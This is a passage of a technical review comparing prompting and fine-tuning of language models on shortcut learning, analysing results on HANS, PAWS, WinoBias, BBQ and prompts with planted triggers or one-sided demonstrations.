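The second experiment removes this difference in difficulty by testing only on the challenge sets. Weber and colleagues compared each model's score when its examples came only from ordinary data with its score when they included challenge-set examples. The challenge-set examples made up a fifth of RoBERTa's fine-tuning data and were put in the prompt for LLaMA and Alpaca. A model that had learned a shortcut from ordinary data should improve once its examples contradict the shortcut. RoBERTa improved a great deal, while the prompted models barely changed. In a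 statistical analysis of the prompted models' accuracy, model size and instruction tuning had clear effects, but the source of the prompt examples had no detectable effect (p = 0.72).

Weber and colleagues took this as evidence that spurious correlations are only a minor problem for prompted models. That is a reasonable conclusion for shortcuts acquired from the demonstrations, but an inherited shortcut would produce the same result. A model that ignored its demonstrations completely would get a slope of exactly 1 in this experiment, no matter how strongly it favoured the shortcut. The prompted models saw about five demonstrations, and five HANS pairs with balanced labels contain only two or three counterexamples, whereas RoBERTa had thousands. In the Bayesian example with prior odds of 1 to 100 against the intended rule, two counterexamples weren't enough to change the model's answer.

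### HANS with later models

Several researchers have since tested newer prompted models on HANS. Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, came closest to repeating the original test. They gave ten models 8 demonstrations from MNLI and tested them on 600 HANS pairs, with these results for six of them:

| Model | Entailed pairs (%) | Non-entailed pairs (%) | Average (%) |
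|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 92 | 81 | 86.5 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion weights) | 94 | 68 | 81 |
| GPT-4 | 97 | 64 | 80.5 |
| PaLM | 98 | 60 | 79 |
| Flan-PaLM | 100 | 39 | 69.5 |
| text-davinci-001 | 56 | 82 | 69 |

Most of the models did much worse when the shortcut gave the wrong answer, though not nearly as badly as the original BERT. GPT-4, the most capable model in the table, was 33 points less accurate on the non-entailed pairs than on the entailed ones. When Mueller and colleagues had the models describe the sentences' grammar before answering, accuracy on the non-entailed pairs fell for eight of the ten. The result from that test may not hold for current models, because these ones came out before developers routinely trained models to reason at length.

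HANS scores also depend heavily on the prompt. Si and colleagues measured 75.3% for the model in the first row, which differs from the score in that row by 11 points. Random variation from testing on 600 pairs is only a point or two, so most of the difference must come from the demonstrations, their number or the way the researchers posed the question. The difference is larger than the one between the prompted model and either fine-tuned model in the original comparison. With the newer figure, code-davinci-002 would have beaten RoBERTa on HANS by 9 points instead of losing by 2. Weber and colleagues found even greater variation when they tried 1,536 combinations of settings on another inference dataset. Large models scored anywhere from below chance to 67%, and the wording of the instruction mattered most.

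Demonstrations can also help with HANS. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a model with 530 billion weights scored 51.6% without demonstrations, then 60.0% and 73.2% as their number increased. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, saw a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 and Mistral models with up to 405 billion weights. Accuracy rose sharply with the first demonstration and levelled off at around ten, and larger models did better. They found little sign of HANS in the pretraining data they checked. However, they apparently drew each test's demonstrations from the test's own dataset. Half of all HANS pairs contradict the shortcut, so these prompts would have contained the counterexamples that MNLI demonstrations lack. Their results show that large models can do the task when the prompt illustrates it well, but not that they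 resist a shortcut the prompt doesn't rule out.

*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports 85.0% on 8,000 PAWS pairs, well above code-davinci-002's 73.7%. But those pairs probably come from the part of PAWS built from Wikipedia, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The other prompted models discussed here date from 2024 or earlier, and current models are far more capable. The older models' scores are evidence about the argument for prompting, but a poor guide to how a current model would do on HANS.

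### Four differences besides the method

Even if prompted models do better, these comparisons can't show that prompting is the reason, because the prompted and fine-tuned models differ in at least four other ways.

The most obvious difference is size. The largest LLaMA model has about 180 times as many weights as the larger RoBERTa. A bigger model may be better at telling who did what to whom, which would help it on HANS and PAWS however it is adapted. But size doesn't guarantee this, as the PAWS results for the 175-billion-weight text-davinci-001 show. Large models can also still rely on shortcuts after fine-tuning. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 to choose among five diagnoses for invented patients. Some training cases included an early suggestion,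 which was right 70% of the time but added no medical evidence. The model then scored 65.8% on cases without a suggestion and 37.0% on the same cases with a misleading one. It may already have tended to go along with suggestions before this training, but its size, more than 20 times that of RoBERTa, clearly didn't prevent the problem. A training method that Gao and colleagues designed to counter it raised the score on cases with a misleading suggestion only to 45.2%.

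Pretraining data differ too. In the comparison by Si and colleagues, BERT and RoBERTa are nearly the same size, but RoBERTa was pretrained on far more text. It scored 5.7 points higher than BERT on HANS but no higher on PAWS. The prompted models were pretrained on even more text, and some on a lot of code. Mueller and colleagues found that models trained on code were better at tasks such as turning a statement into a question, which also require attention to sentence structure, but code gave no clear advantage on HANS.

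The third difference is the number of labelled examples. Fine-tuning on MNLI uses hundreds of thousands, while the prompts contained between 5 and 16, so the models differ in both the amount of data and the method of adaptation. If the prompted model does better, it may be because its weights stayed fixed, or because the prompt had too few MNLI examples for it to learn the dataset's quirks. Fine-tuning on 16 examples would help to separate these explanations.

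Some of the prompted models were instruction-tuned, with inconsistent effects. Alpaca had slightly better slopes than LLaMA, but Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, scored 39% on the non-entailed HANS pairs, compared with 60% for PaLM. Instruction tuning also changes a model's weights using labelled tasks, which may include inference or paraphrase datasets, so an instruction-tuned model that is prompted is also partly a fine-tuned model.

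The performance of fine-tuned models also varies. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reports that copies of BERT with similar scores on ordinary test data can differ widely in how they generalize. According to *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), training BERT for more than 10 passes through the data, instead of the usual 3, significantly improves its HANS accuracy, which agrees with Tu and colleagues' findings. Fine-tuned models in these studies score from about 52% to 77% on HANS, depending on the model and its training. The lowest of these scores is below those of all the prompted models in the table above, but the highest is above those of some prompted models.

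Weber and colleagues say their comparison isn't "fair". They note that the models differ in size and data, and that the creators of some harder datasets chose items specifically because models like RoBERTa got them wrong. They wanted to compare the two methods as people actually use them, which is useful for someone choosing between a small fine-tuned model and a large prompted one. Testing whether the method itself makes the difference requires fine-tuning and prompting the same model with the same examples, as Mosbach and colleagues did in 2023.

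## Prompting and fine-tuning compared on the same model

Testing whether prompting itself protects against shortcuts requires both prompting and fine-tuning the same model. Two studies did this, or something close to it, and their results on HANS seem to disagree. In one, fine-tuning harmed a model that had handled word overlap fairly well beforehand. In the other, fine-tuned models did about as well as prompted models of the same size, and sometimes much better.

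### One model before and after fine-tuning

Utama and colleagues used RoBERTa-large, which was pretrained to fill in missing words. They turned each MNLI pair into a sentence with a gap, such as "The managers near the scientist resigned? ___, the scientist resigned." The model's answer was whichever of three words it gave the highest probability in the gap: "yes" for entailment, "maybe" for neutral or "no" for contradiction. The model can answer in this format without any training, so its scores before and after fine-tuning are directly comparable. The more usual kind of fine-tuning adds a new output layer with random weights, so the model's scores before training aren't meaningful.

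They fine-tuned the model on 16 to 512 examples per label, with five random samples of each size, and took the median score. They did the same for QQP and SNLI, an older inference dataset with its own challenge set of scrambled sentences.

| Test data | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned, 512 examples per label | Fine-tuned with a penalty on moving weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 51.1 | 84.3 | 82.7 |
| HANS | 62.6 | 54.8 | 60.2 |
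| QQP | 35.4 | 82.1 | 81.5 |
| PAWS | 51.8 | 29.6 | 37.1 |
| SNLI | 49.7 | 88.1 | 87.6 |
| Scrambled sentences | 64.7 | 50.1 | 55.4 |

(The QQP and PAWS figures are F1 scores, which balance missed paraphrases against false alarms. The rest are accuracies.)

Fine-tuning greatly improved the model on all three ordinary datasets but made it worse on all three challenge sets. This happened because, as the number of training examples grew, the model gradually came to answer "entailment" almost every time the two sentences shared words. On the HANS pairs that share words in any order, accuracy rose to 100% when "entailment" was the right answer and fell below 10% when it wasn't. The usual kind of fine-tuning gave an even lower HANS score of 52.6%, so the format didn't cause the decline.

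This is good evidence that fine-tuning can teach a shortcut to a model that didn't rely on it much before. It is weaker evidence about in-context learning, because the zero-shot model was given no demonstrations, while the fine-tuned model was trained on 1,536 labelled MNLI pairs. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of changing the weights from the effect of providing the examples, and a prompt with the same pairs might have taught the shortcut too. RoBERTa is a poor model for testing that, since models of its type aren't good at in-context learning.

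### Keeping the weights near their starting point

Utama and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning was overwriting something useful from pretraining. To limit the damage, they added a penalty for moving the weights. Training then minimises

α × task loss + (1 − α) × (λ/2) × Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where the task loss measures the model's errors on the labelled examples, θᵢ is the current value of a weight and θᵢ* is its value after pretraining. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α sets the balance between the two terms, which shifts towards the task loss as training goes on. Because the penalty squares each change, moving a weight twice as far costs four times as much. Training will therefore make a large change only if it removes enough errors to be worth the cost.

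The idea comes from elastic weight consolidation, which gives more protection to the weights that matter most for the model's earlier abilities. Identifying those weights normally requires some of the original training data, so Utama and colleagues protected all weights equally instead.

The penalty recovered about 70% of the loss on HANS and about a third of the loss on the other two challenge sets. It lowered performance on ordinary data by no more than 1.6 points. Freezing part of the network worked less well. With the lowest 18 layers fixed, the model scored 61.6% on HANS, but its MNLI accuracy dropped to 76.5% and it did worse on the scrambled sentences than after normal fine-tuning.

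One can also undo part of the change after fine-tuning. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, fine-tuned three newer models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on MNLI, QQP and two other datasets. They subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and used singular value decomposition to split each table of differences into components ordered by size. Then they kept only the largest 5% to 20% of the components. This narrowed the accuracy gap between examples that fit the shortcut and examples that don't by 23% to 68%, while overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points. They propose that fine-tuning stores shortcuts mostly in the smaller components. On MNLI and QQP, though, they can't rule out that removing these components helps partly by moving the model back towards its original state.

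Sun and Troitskii also ran a more extreme test with film reviews, in which they put a marker at the start of every negative training review and no positive one. Fine-tuning reduced the smallest model's score on a balanced test from about 87% to about 51%. The text of the reviews still supported the right answers, and the model could already judge sentiment well from it before fine-tuning. But it misjudged some reviews, while the marker matched the label in every training example. In terms of the odds formula, the training data therefore favoured the marker, and a good prior doesn't help much against a large number of such examples.

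### The same model and the same number of examples

*Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on the same models with the same amount of data. The seven models, all from the OPT family, range from 125 million to 30 billion parameters and share their pretraining data. Each model got 16 labelled examples, either as demonstrations in its prompt or as training data for 40 passes of fine-tuning. The researchers repeated this with ten random sets of examples.

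The examples came from MNLI, without its "neutral" pairs, or from RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment), a smaller inference dataset with two labels. The challenge set was the part of HANS in which the shared words can come in any order. The table gives fine-tuning's average lead over prompting on HANS, in percentage points. The researchers had to choose one *checkpoint* (a copy of the model saved during fine-tuning) from each run.

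| Weights | RTE examples, checkpoint chosen on RTE | RTE examples, checkpoint chosen on HANS | MNLI examples, checkpoint chosen on MNLI | MNLI examples, checkpoint chosen on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 3 | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| 6.7 billion | 12 | 15 | 9 | 12 |
| 13 billion | 11 | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 6 | 0 | 10 |

With checkpoints chosen on RTE, fine-tuning beat prompting on HANS by 12 points at 6.7 billion parameters and 11 points at 13 billion. Prompting was 2 points ahead at 30 billion, but that difference isn't significant, and prompting didn't significantly beat fine-tuning at any other size. The two methods scored within about a point of each other on RTE at the three largest sizes, so fine-tuning's lead on HANS doesn't come with a lower score on ordinary data. Such a trade-off was the main weakness of the comparison between GPT-3 and RoBERTa on HANS.

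The same results show that comparing models of different sizes can mislead. The prompted 30-billion-parameter model beat the fine-tuned 125-million and 350-million models on HANS by 11 and 9 points. A researcher who had tested only these three models would have concluded that prompting is more robust. The difference in size may also partly explain the results of Si and colleagues and Weber and colleagues, who compared large prompted models with RoBERTa.

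However, the prompted models scored poorly. With RTE examples, the prompted 30-billion-parameter model averaged 60.5% on HANS. The differences between models imply that prompting scored about 50%, or chance, at every size up to 6.7 billion. Fine-tuning's 12-point lead at 6.7 billion parameters therefore shows that it beat chance when prompting did not. The lead does not show that the prompted model was using the shortcut, because guessing and the shared-words rule score the same on HANS. Fine-tuning reached only about 64% at best with checkpoints chosen on RTE, so neither method made these models robust.

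Mosbach and colleagues repeated the RTE experiment with five Pythia models, another family whose models share the same pretraining data. Fine-tuning beat prompting by 2 to 8 points at four sizes and matched it at the fifth. Their paraphrase experiment was less informative because only 10 of 70 fine-tuned models did better on QQP than always giving the more common answer, which left little skill to test on PAWS.

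### Choosing a checkpoint

At 30 billion parameters, whether fine-tuning beats prompting on HANS depends on how the checkpoint is chosen. Fine-tuned models are 6 to 10 points ahead when it is chosen on HANS, but level or slightly behind when it is chosen on ordinary data. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning beats prompting at this size on both kinds of data, but their HANS results support this only when checkpoints are chosen on HANS. On ordinary data, fine-tuning was about level with prompting on RTE and 6 to 10 points behind on MNLI.

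Choosing checkpoints by their HANS scores gives fine-tuning an unusual advantage, because someone who doesn't know about the shortcut can't build a challenge set for it. If they do know, they need few labelled examples. In a test with the 13-billion-parameter model, 50 HANS pairs were enough to tell good checkpoints from bad ones, and scores on those 50 had a correlation of 0.99 with scores on the full set. But the same 50 pairs could also be used to choose better demonstrations for prompting. The prompted 30-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7% on HANS across ten samples of MNLI demonstrations and scored 72.3% with the best sample. In the comparison above, the prompted models' demonstrations were not chosen this way.

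The choice of checkpoint matters because a model's accuracy on ordinary data is a poor predictor of its accuracy on the challenge set. In some runs HANS accuracy fluctuated a lot, and in a few it changed abruptly after about 75 training steps. Tu and colleagues had already warned against choosing models by ordinary accuracy alone, because BERT's HANS accuracy kept rising long after its MNLI accuracy had levelled off. Stopping training when ordinary accuracy levels off usually produces a model that relies on the shortcut more than necessary.

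### Why the studies disagree

Utama and colleagues found that more training examples made RoBERTa worse on HANS. Mosbach and colleagues found that larger OPT models got better on HANS as the training data grew from 16 to 128 examples, while the smallest models kept doing poorly. Mosbach and colleagues attribute the disagreement to model size, since RoBERTa-large has only about 350 million weights. This is consistent with their own results, in which an OPT model with 350 million weights also did badly on HANS.

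Size can't be the whole explanation, because RoBERTa-large can do well on HANS when trained on far more data. The three results below come from two studies with somewhat different training methods. The exact differences therefore don't mean much, but the overall pattern is clear. The last column uses Tu and colleagues' count of 727 exceptions in MNLI.

| Labelled MNLI pairs seen by RoBERTa-large | HANS accuracy (%) | Expected counterexamples to the shared-words rule |
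|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.6 | 0 |
| 1,536 | 54.8 | about 3 |
| about 393,000 | 77.1 | 727 |

A moderate amount of fine-tuning is worse than none, and a large amount is better than either. This is probably because 1,536 pairs are enough for the model to learn that shared words go with entailment, but include only about three clear exceptions. The full dataset has hundreds, and the model learns from them with enough passes. This would also explain why Utama and colleagues found that the number of passes mattered less than the number of examples, whereas Tu and colleagues saw large gains from longer training. Repeating three exceptions probably doesn't teach a model much about word order.

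Tu and colleagues have more direct evidence that the exceptions matter. They trained BERT on QQP together with several other sentence-pair datasets, which raised its accuracy on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9%. When they removed 228 of the roughly 364,000 QQP training pairs, all with the same words but different meanings, accuracy fell to 38.2%. Removing 228 random pairs instead lowered it only to 44.3%.

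The kind of exception also seems to matter, since the smaller version of RoBERTa did best on the shortcut that its training data contradicted most often. About 85% of the 727 exceptions in MNLI break the rule about shared words in any order, and few break the narrower rules about unbroken stretches and grammatical units. After fine-tuning, the model scored 88.5% on HANS pairs that test shared words in any order, 63.9% on unbroken stretches and 70.0% on grammatical units. Part of this gap may be because the first kind of pair is easier, since the prompted GPT-3 model code-davinci-002 also did best on it with only 16 demonstrations.

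Exceptions can't explain the gains of the larger OPT models, though, because a random sample of 128 MNLI pairs contains less than one full-overlap exception on average. Something from pretraining, perhaps a better grasp of sentence structure, must have kept these models from adopting the shortcut. Fine-tuning may then have helped mainly by making the task clear.

Neither study supports the view that models learn shortcuts because fine-tuning changes their weights. Shortcuts did the most damage when a small model trained on enough data to learn the correlation but too little to learn its exceptions. Premise 1 of the argument for prompting still holds, since shortcuts can come from the task's training data. But with 16 examples, fine-tuning is no riskier than prompting, at least in the models that Mosbach and colleagues tested.

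### Learning new facts

More recently, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) found a clear advantage for in-context learning, but on a different kind of problem. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, they gave Gemini 1.5 Flash information it couldn't have seen in pretraining, either by fine-tuning the model on it or by putting it in the prompt. They then asked the model about unstated implications of that information.

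One dataset described invented celebrities. During fine-tuning, the model saw a name followed by a description, such as the title of a film the person had directed. In the test, it saw the description and had to choose the name. The fine-tuned model scored close to zero, while the model with the same material in its prompt was almost always right. Prompting also did better at reversing made-up comparisons (inferring from "femp are more dangerous than glon" that glon are less dangerous than femp) and much better on simple logical deductions. Its advantage was smaller on a larger set of facts about 110 renamed categories of animals and objects, and it almost disappeared when the model had to work out a category's properties from a single fact about it.

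Reversing a statement differs from resisting a shortcut in two ways. First, the prompted model could look up the facts while it answered, but the fine-tuned model had to recall them from its weights. On HANS, both sentences are in the input whether the model is prompted or fine-tuned, so recall isn't the difficulty. Second, the training data for HANS fit two rules that give different answers on later examples, and the model has to settle on one. "Femp are more dangerous than glon" has only one correct reversal, and a model that fails to find it hasn't necessarily learned a wrong rule.

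The celebrity test does contain something like a shortcut, however. For other celebrities, the training data included examples with the description first and the name last, so the fine-tuned model learned which names tend to come at the end. This helped in training, but in the test the model kept choosing those names whatever the description was, and it scored well below chance. The model didn't do this when it had all the documents in the prompt.

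This weakness of fine-tuning is also fairly easy to fix. Lampinen and colleagues put the training documents in a model's prompt, had it write out what followed from them, and added these inferences to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the larger dataset often did better than prompting. So in-context learning can supply the examples that fine-tuning lacks, much as extra HANS pairs did for BERT.

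### Different kinds of fine-tuning

Developers train models in several ways after pretraining, and some may teach shortcuts more easily than others. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares three of these methods on Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion weights. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce good answers. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, making the better one more likely relative to the worse. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only single answers marked as good or bad.

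The researchers built a misleading pattern into either 10% or 90% of the training data, then tested the models on broader data. The table shows average accuracy at the two levels for four of their nine patterns.

| Pattern in the training data | SFT, 10% → 90% | DPO, 10% → 90% | KTO, 10% → 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: correct answers are all between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
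| Questions about a document: good answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Questions about a document: the answer comes late in the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Questions about a document: the good answer is always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO are relatively robust in maths and that SFT is better for questions about documents. This holds for overall accuracy, but the change between the two columns better measures how much a pattern influenced the model. By that measure, SFT was the most easily influenced on documents, losing 36 points in the worst case while DPO lost less than 3. In maths, SFT improved with more of the misleading pattern, which is hard to explain as shortcut learning.

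DPO may look stable because it changed the models less. SFT made three passes through the data, while DPO made one, and SFT's learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) was almost seven times as high. A model that hardly moves from its starting point won't pick up many shortcuts, as Utama and colleagues' penalty showed, but it won't learn much of the task either. These experiments include no prompted models, so they bear only indirectly on the main question. They suggest that results for "fine-tuning" depend a good deal on the method, the learning rate and the number of passes.

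### Artificial languages

A model may also have seen MNLI, or text very like it, in pretraining. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing languages. Each language is a set of strings, such as sequences of digits, that follow a hidden grammar. They tested 18 models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, gave both methods the same example strings without any instruction, and fine-tuned for the number of passes that worked best. They argue that some earlier studies favoured prompting by fine-tuning too briefly. Awadalla and colleagues, for instance, used only 2 to 5 passes.

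To measure what a model had learned, Ghosh and colleagues checked whether it assigned higher probability to valid strings than to strings with a single error. Their score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Given enough examples, such as 512, all the fine-tuned models scored above 0.99. Scores for in-context learning varied much more. With up to 32 examples, model-family averages ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen. When both methods had the same number of examples, fine-tuning usually scored higher, though a few models scored nearly as well with prompting alone.

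They then tested the models on versions of the language with one to five grammar rules changed. The two methods did about equally well, and both did well only when a single rule had changed. So fine-tuning's advantage on the original language didn't carry over to the altered ones.

That result is less relevant to shortcuts than it may seem, because the altered languages change the correct rule itself, whereas HANS keeps the intended rule and only makes the shortcut fail. A model that had mastered the original grammar would be right to assign the new strings low probability, so a low score on them doesn't mean that the model learned the wrong thing.

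Ghosh and colleagues also compared the methods on MNLI, training on some genres of text and testing on others. Fine-tuning did better on both the familiar and the new genres. But the workers who wrote MNLI's hypotheses had nearly the same task in every genre, with slightly different instructions. The shared-words rule therefore probably works about as well in a new genre as in an old one, so a model that relied on it could easily pass this test.

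## Shortcuts picked up from the examples in the prompt

Most prompts in the comparisons so far contained demonstrations drawn at random from ordinary data. A given shortcut may not appear in them, so these prompts hardly test premise 2, that a few demonstrations carry too little evidence to establish a shortcut. Experimenters can test it directly by planting a shortcut that fits every demonstration.

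### A marker on one label

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, planted shortcuts in prompts that ask whether a review is positive or negative. They chose a trigger, either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut.", and put it at the end of every demonstration with one label. If that label is "positive", a model can fit the demonstrations by going by what each review says or by answering "positive" whenever the trigger appears. To see which rule a model followed, they added the same trigger to test reviews with the other label. A model that went only by the trigger would get all of these wrong.

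Each prompt had four demonstrations. On SST2, a dataset of film reviews, the OPT model with 13 billion weights scored 96.0% when neither the demonstrations nor the test reviews contained a trigger. Its score fell by 20.6 points when the planted trigger was a word and by 33.7 points when it was a sentence. Even with the sentence trigger, it was right about 62% of the time, so it still judged most reviews by their content. GPT-2-large, a much weaker model, fell from 63.3% to 12.2% with the word trigger, which means it followed the trigger almost every time.

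A stray sentence might lower accuracy just by confusing the model, so Tang and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, the trigger was in the demonstrations but not in the test reviews, and the OPT model's accuracy on SST2 fell by only 1.6 points with a trigger word and 3.6 points with a trigger sentence. In the second, the trigger was in the test reviews but not in the demonstrations, and accuracy changed by less than 4 points on every dataset. The large drops therefore occur only when the trigger is in both places. These controls can't determine whether the model learned a rule about the trigger or copied the label of the demonstration most similar to the test review, but either would be a shortcut.

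In prompts with eight demonstrations, a trigger in a single demonstration lowered accuracy more than a trigger in four of them. Tang and colleagues see this as a remarkable ability to spot shortcuts. The result is hard to reconcile with the Bayesian account, because four matching examples should be stronger evidence for the shortcut than one.

A writing style can also be the trigger. Accuracy fell noticeably when all the demonstrations with one label were in the style of Shakespeare or the Bible, which is closer to something that could happen by accident than a strange sentence is. Selecting the demonstrations that gave the best accuracy on ordinary reviews didn't prevent the problem. The strong form of premise 2 is therefore false, at least for these models.

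### Whether larger models are worse

Tang and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts. Their results for the four OPT models support this only in part. The table shows how many points each model lost. In the last column, the task was to find a film director's name in a question. The demonstrations had markers around the director's name, but the test questions had them around an actor's name.

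| Weights | Film reviews, word | Film reviews, sentence | Product reviews, word | Product reviews, sentence | Director's name, word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 5.8 | 21.8 | 7.8 | 49.8 | 15.6 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.8 | 27.4 | 3.8 | 58.6 | 13.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 8.5 | 23.6 | 5.4 | 49.2 | 6.8 |
| 13 billion | 20.6 | 33.7 | 24.4 | 34.6 | 6.6 |

The largest model lost the most accuracy in three of the four review columns, but it lost the least on product reviews with the sentence trigger. The three smaller models show no clear trend in any of the review columns. On directors' names, the larger models did better. With the word trigger, accuracy fell by about 1 point on average for the smaller GPT-2 model and by 34 for the larger one. This gap is weaker support for the claim than it seems, because the smaller model was already guessing on ordinary reviews and had little accuracy to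 lose.

A clearer trend comes from Hindsight Neglect, the betting task in *Inverse Scaling* in which every good bet in the demonstrations won and every bad one lost. A bet's expected value is each possible result multiplied by its probability, added together. Here are two of the ten demonstrations from one prompt, followed by the test question:

| | Bet | Outcome | Expected value | Right decision? |
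|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 91% chance of losing $900, 9% chance of winning $5 | Lost $900 | −$818.55 | No |
| Demonstration | 30% chance of losing $5, 70% chance of winning $250 | Won $250 | +$173.50 | Yes |
| Test question | 94% chance of losing $50, 6% chance of winning $5 | Won $5 | −$46.70 | No |

A model that answers "yes" whenever the player won gets all ten demonstrations right and the test question wrong. On a sample of the questions, people agreed with every intended answer. The models scored around chance until their training used roughly 10²² arithmetic operations, then fell below it. *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) found that eight Pythia models also got worse on this task, both with size and with more training.

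The trend then reversed with the largest PaLM model, which recovered much of the lost accuracy. GPT-4 also broke the pattern, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). *Inverse Scaling* gives a plausible explanation for similar reversals on related tasks. The smallest models can apply neither the easy rule nor the hard one. Larger ones can apply only the easy rule, so they are consistently wrong, and the largest can apply both. This would also explain why the results on size conflict, since larger models are better at both detecting shortcuts and doing the intended task.

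A model that can apply both rules could still follow either one. The demonstrations fit both, so GPT-4 must also have had some preference for expected value. The question may have contributed to this preference, because it asks about the decision, not the result.

### When the model already does the task well

*DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, includes a planted shortcut that GPT-4 mostly avoided. For each of six sentence types from HANS, the researchers wrote prompts with eight pairs of that type, all with the same answer, and eight ordinary inference pairs with the opposite answer. The sentence type therefore predicted the answer in all 16 demonstrations. They then tested the models on 2,000 pairs of the same type, half entailed and half not. They ran each type twice, once with "entailed" as the planted answer and once with "not entailed".

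Without demonstrations, GPT-4 was right on at least 95% of the pairs for four of the six types. The one-sided demonstrations did no harm on those four types, where its accuracy was nearly identical for entailed and non-entailed pairs and rose to 100% on some types. GPT-4 apparently learned from the demonstrations what the task was without adopting the shortcut.

The results were very different for sentences with a clause after a verb. "The professors knew that the students ran" implies that the students ran, but "The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted" doesn't imply that the tourists shouted. When every demonstration of this type had the answer "not entailed", GPT-4 gave the same answer to almost every pair, so it scored 51% and its accuracy on the two halves of the test differed by 98 percentage points.

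GPT-4 did badly even without demonstrations, scoring 58% with a difference of 84 points between the two halves. The planted shortcut only made an existing bias more extreme, although *DecodingTrust* presents this as a case of demonstrations misleading the model. GPT-4's accuracy rose to 67% when the planted answer was "entailed", which suggests that it already leaned towards "not entailed". GPT-3.5 seems to have leaned the other way, because the "not entailed" demonstrations raised its accuracy from 59% to 78%. The same demonstrations can therefore harm one model and help another, depending on what each already tends to answer. This fits Song and colleagues' suspicion that an instinctive preference makes the matching shortcut easier to acquire.

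### One-sided examples

Si and colleagues, who found small gaps on HANS and PAWS when they gave GPT-3 random demonstrations, also tried deliberately chosen ones. They used WinoBias, a dataset that tests for gender stereotypes about occupations by asking which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. The right answer fits the stereotype in half of the test sentences and contradicts it in the other half. The table shows the results for code-davinci-002 on the harder sentences, in which grammar alone doesn't settle the answer.

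| 16 demonstrations | Accuracy where the stereotype is right (%) | Accuracy where it is wrong (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 89.2 | 81.1 | 8.1 |
| All fit the stereotype | 93.4 | 42.4 | 51.0 |
| All contradict the stereotype | 50.8 | 80.8 | −30.0 |

All of these demonstrations have correct answers. When every answer fits the stereotype, "choose the stereotypical person" explains them as well as the intended rule does, and the difference grows by 43 points. The difference moves 38 points in the opposite direction when every answer contradicts the stereotype. Both changes are far larger than the 8-point difference under the balanced prompt, so most of the effect comes from the demonstrations, not from a stereotype the model already had.

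One-sided demonstrations did much less damage on sentences whose grammar determines the answer, where the difference rose only from 3.7 to 12.2 points. As with GPT-4 on the easier HANS types, the shortcut had less influence where the model had a reliable way to find the right answer.

A second experiment used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. In the ambiguous questions, the text doesn't give enough information to choose a person, so the right answer is a neutral one such as "Cannot be determined." When Si and colleagues gave the model eight ambiguous questions as demonstrations, each with the stereotypical person as its answer, the model got only 2.6% of ambiguous test questions right. Unlike the WinoBias demonstrations, these contradict the intended rule, so it was reasonable for the model to abandon that rule.

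Si and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 picks up the bias of its demonstrations, but their results suggest that it relied on stereotypes it already had. When the answers in the demonstrations went against the stereotype, accuracy was almost the same, at 2.5%. The bias score, which measures how far the model favours stereotypical answers when it names someone, was nearly unchanged, at 23.6 compared with 24.7. If the model had copied the bias in its demonstrations, the score here should have been negative. More likely, it learned from both prompts to avoid the neutral answer and then had to choose between the people, which exposed the stereotypes it had inherited from pretraining.

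Si and colleagues then added an instruction to treat all groups equally and to choose the unknown option when there isn't enough information. Accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 2.6% to 96.6%, and the bias score fell to 1.9. But on questions whose text gives the answer, accuracy fell from 97.3% to 51.5%. The instruction replaced one overly simple rule with another, and the model chose "unknown" even when the text gave the answer. A balanced set of demonstrations worked better overall, with 96.8% accuracy on the ambiguous questions and 76.0% on the unambiguous ones.

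### Length

All of these shortcuts involve the content or wording of the examples. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, tested length, which few people would check when writing a prompt. They took the demonstrations for one label from the longest texts in a dataset and those for the other label from the shortest, then sorted the test items into six groups by length. A model that had learned to rely on length should do best on test items whose length matched the demonstrations for their label.

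Five models with 2.7 to 8 billion weights did show this pattern on HANS and a version of PAWS. On HANS, an average difference of about three words between the labels was enough to produce it. Among OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion weights, size had no consistent effect, which is another reason to doubt that larger models are generally more susceptible.

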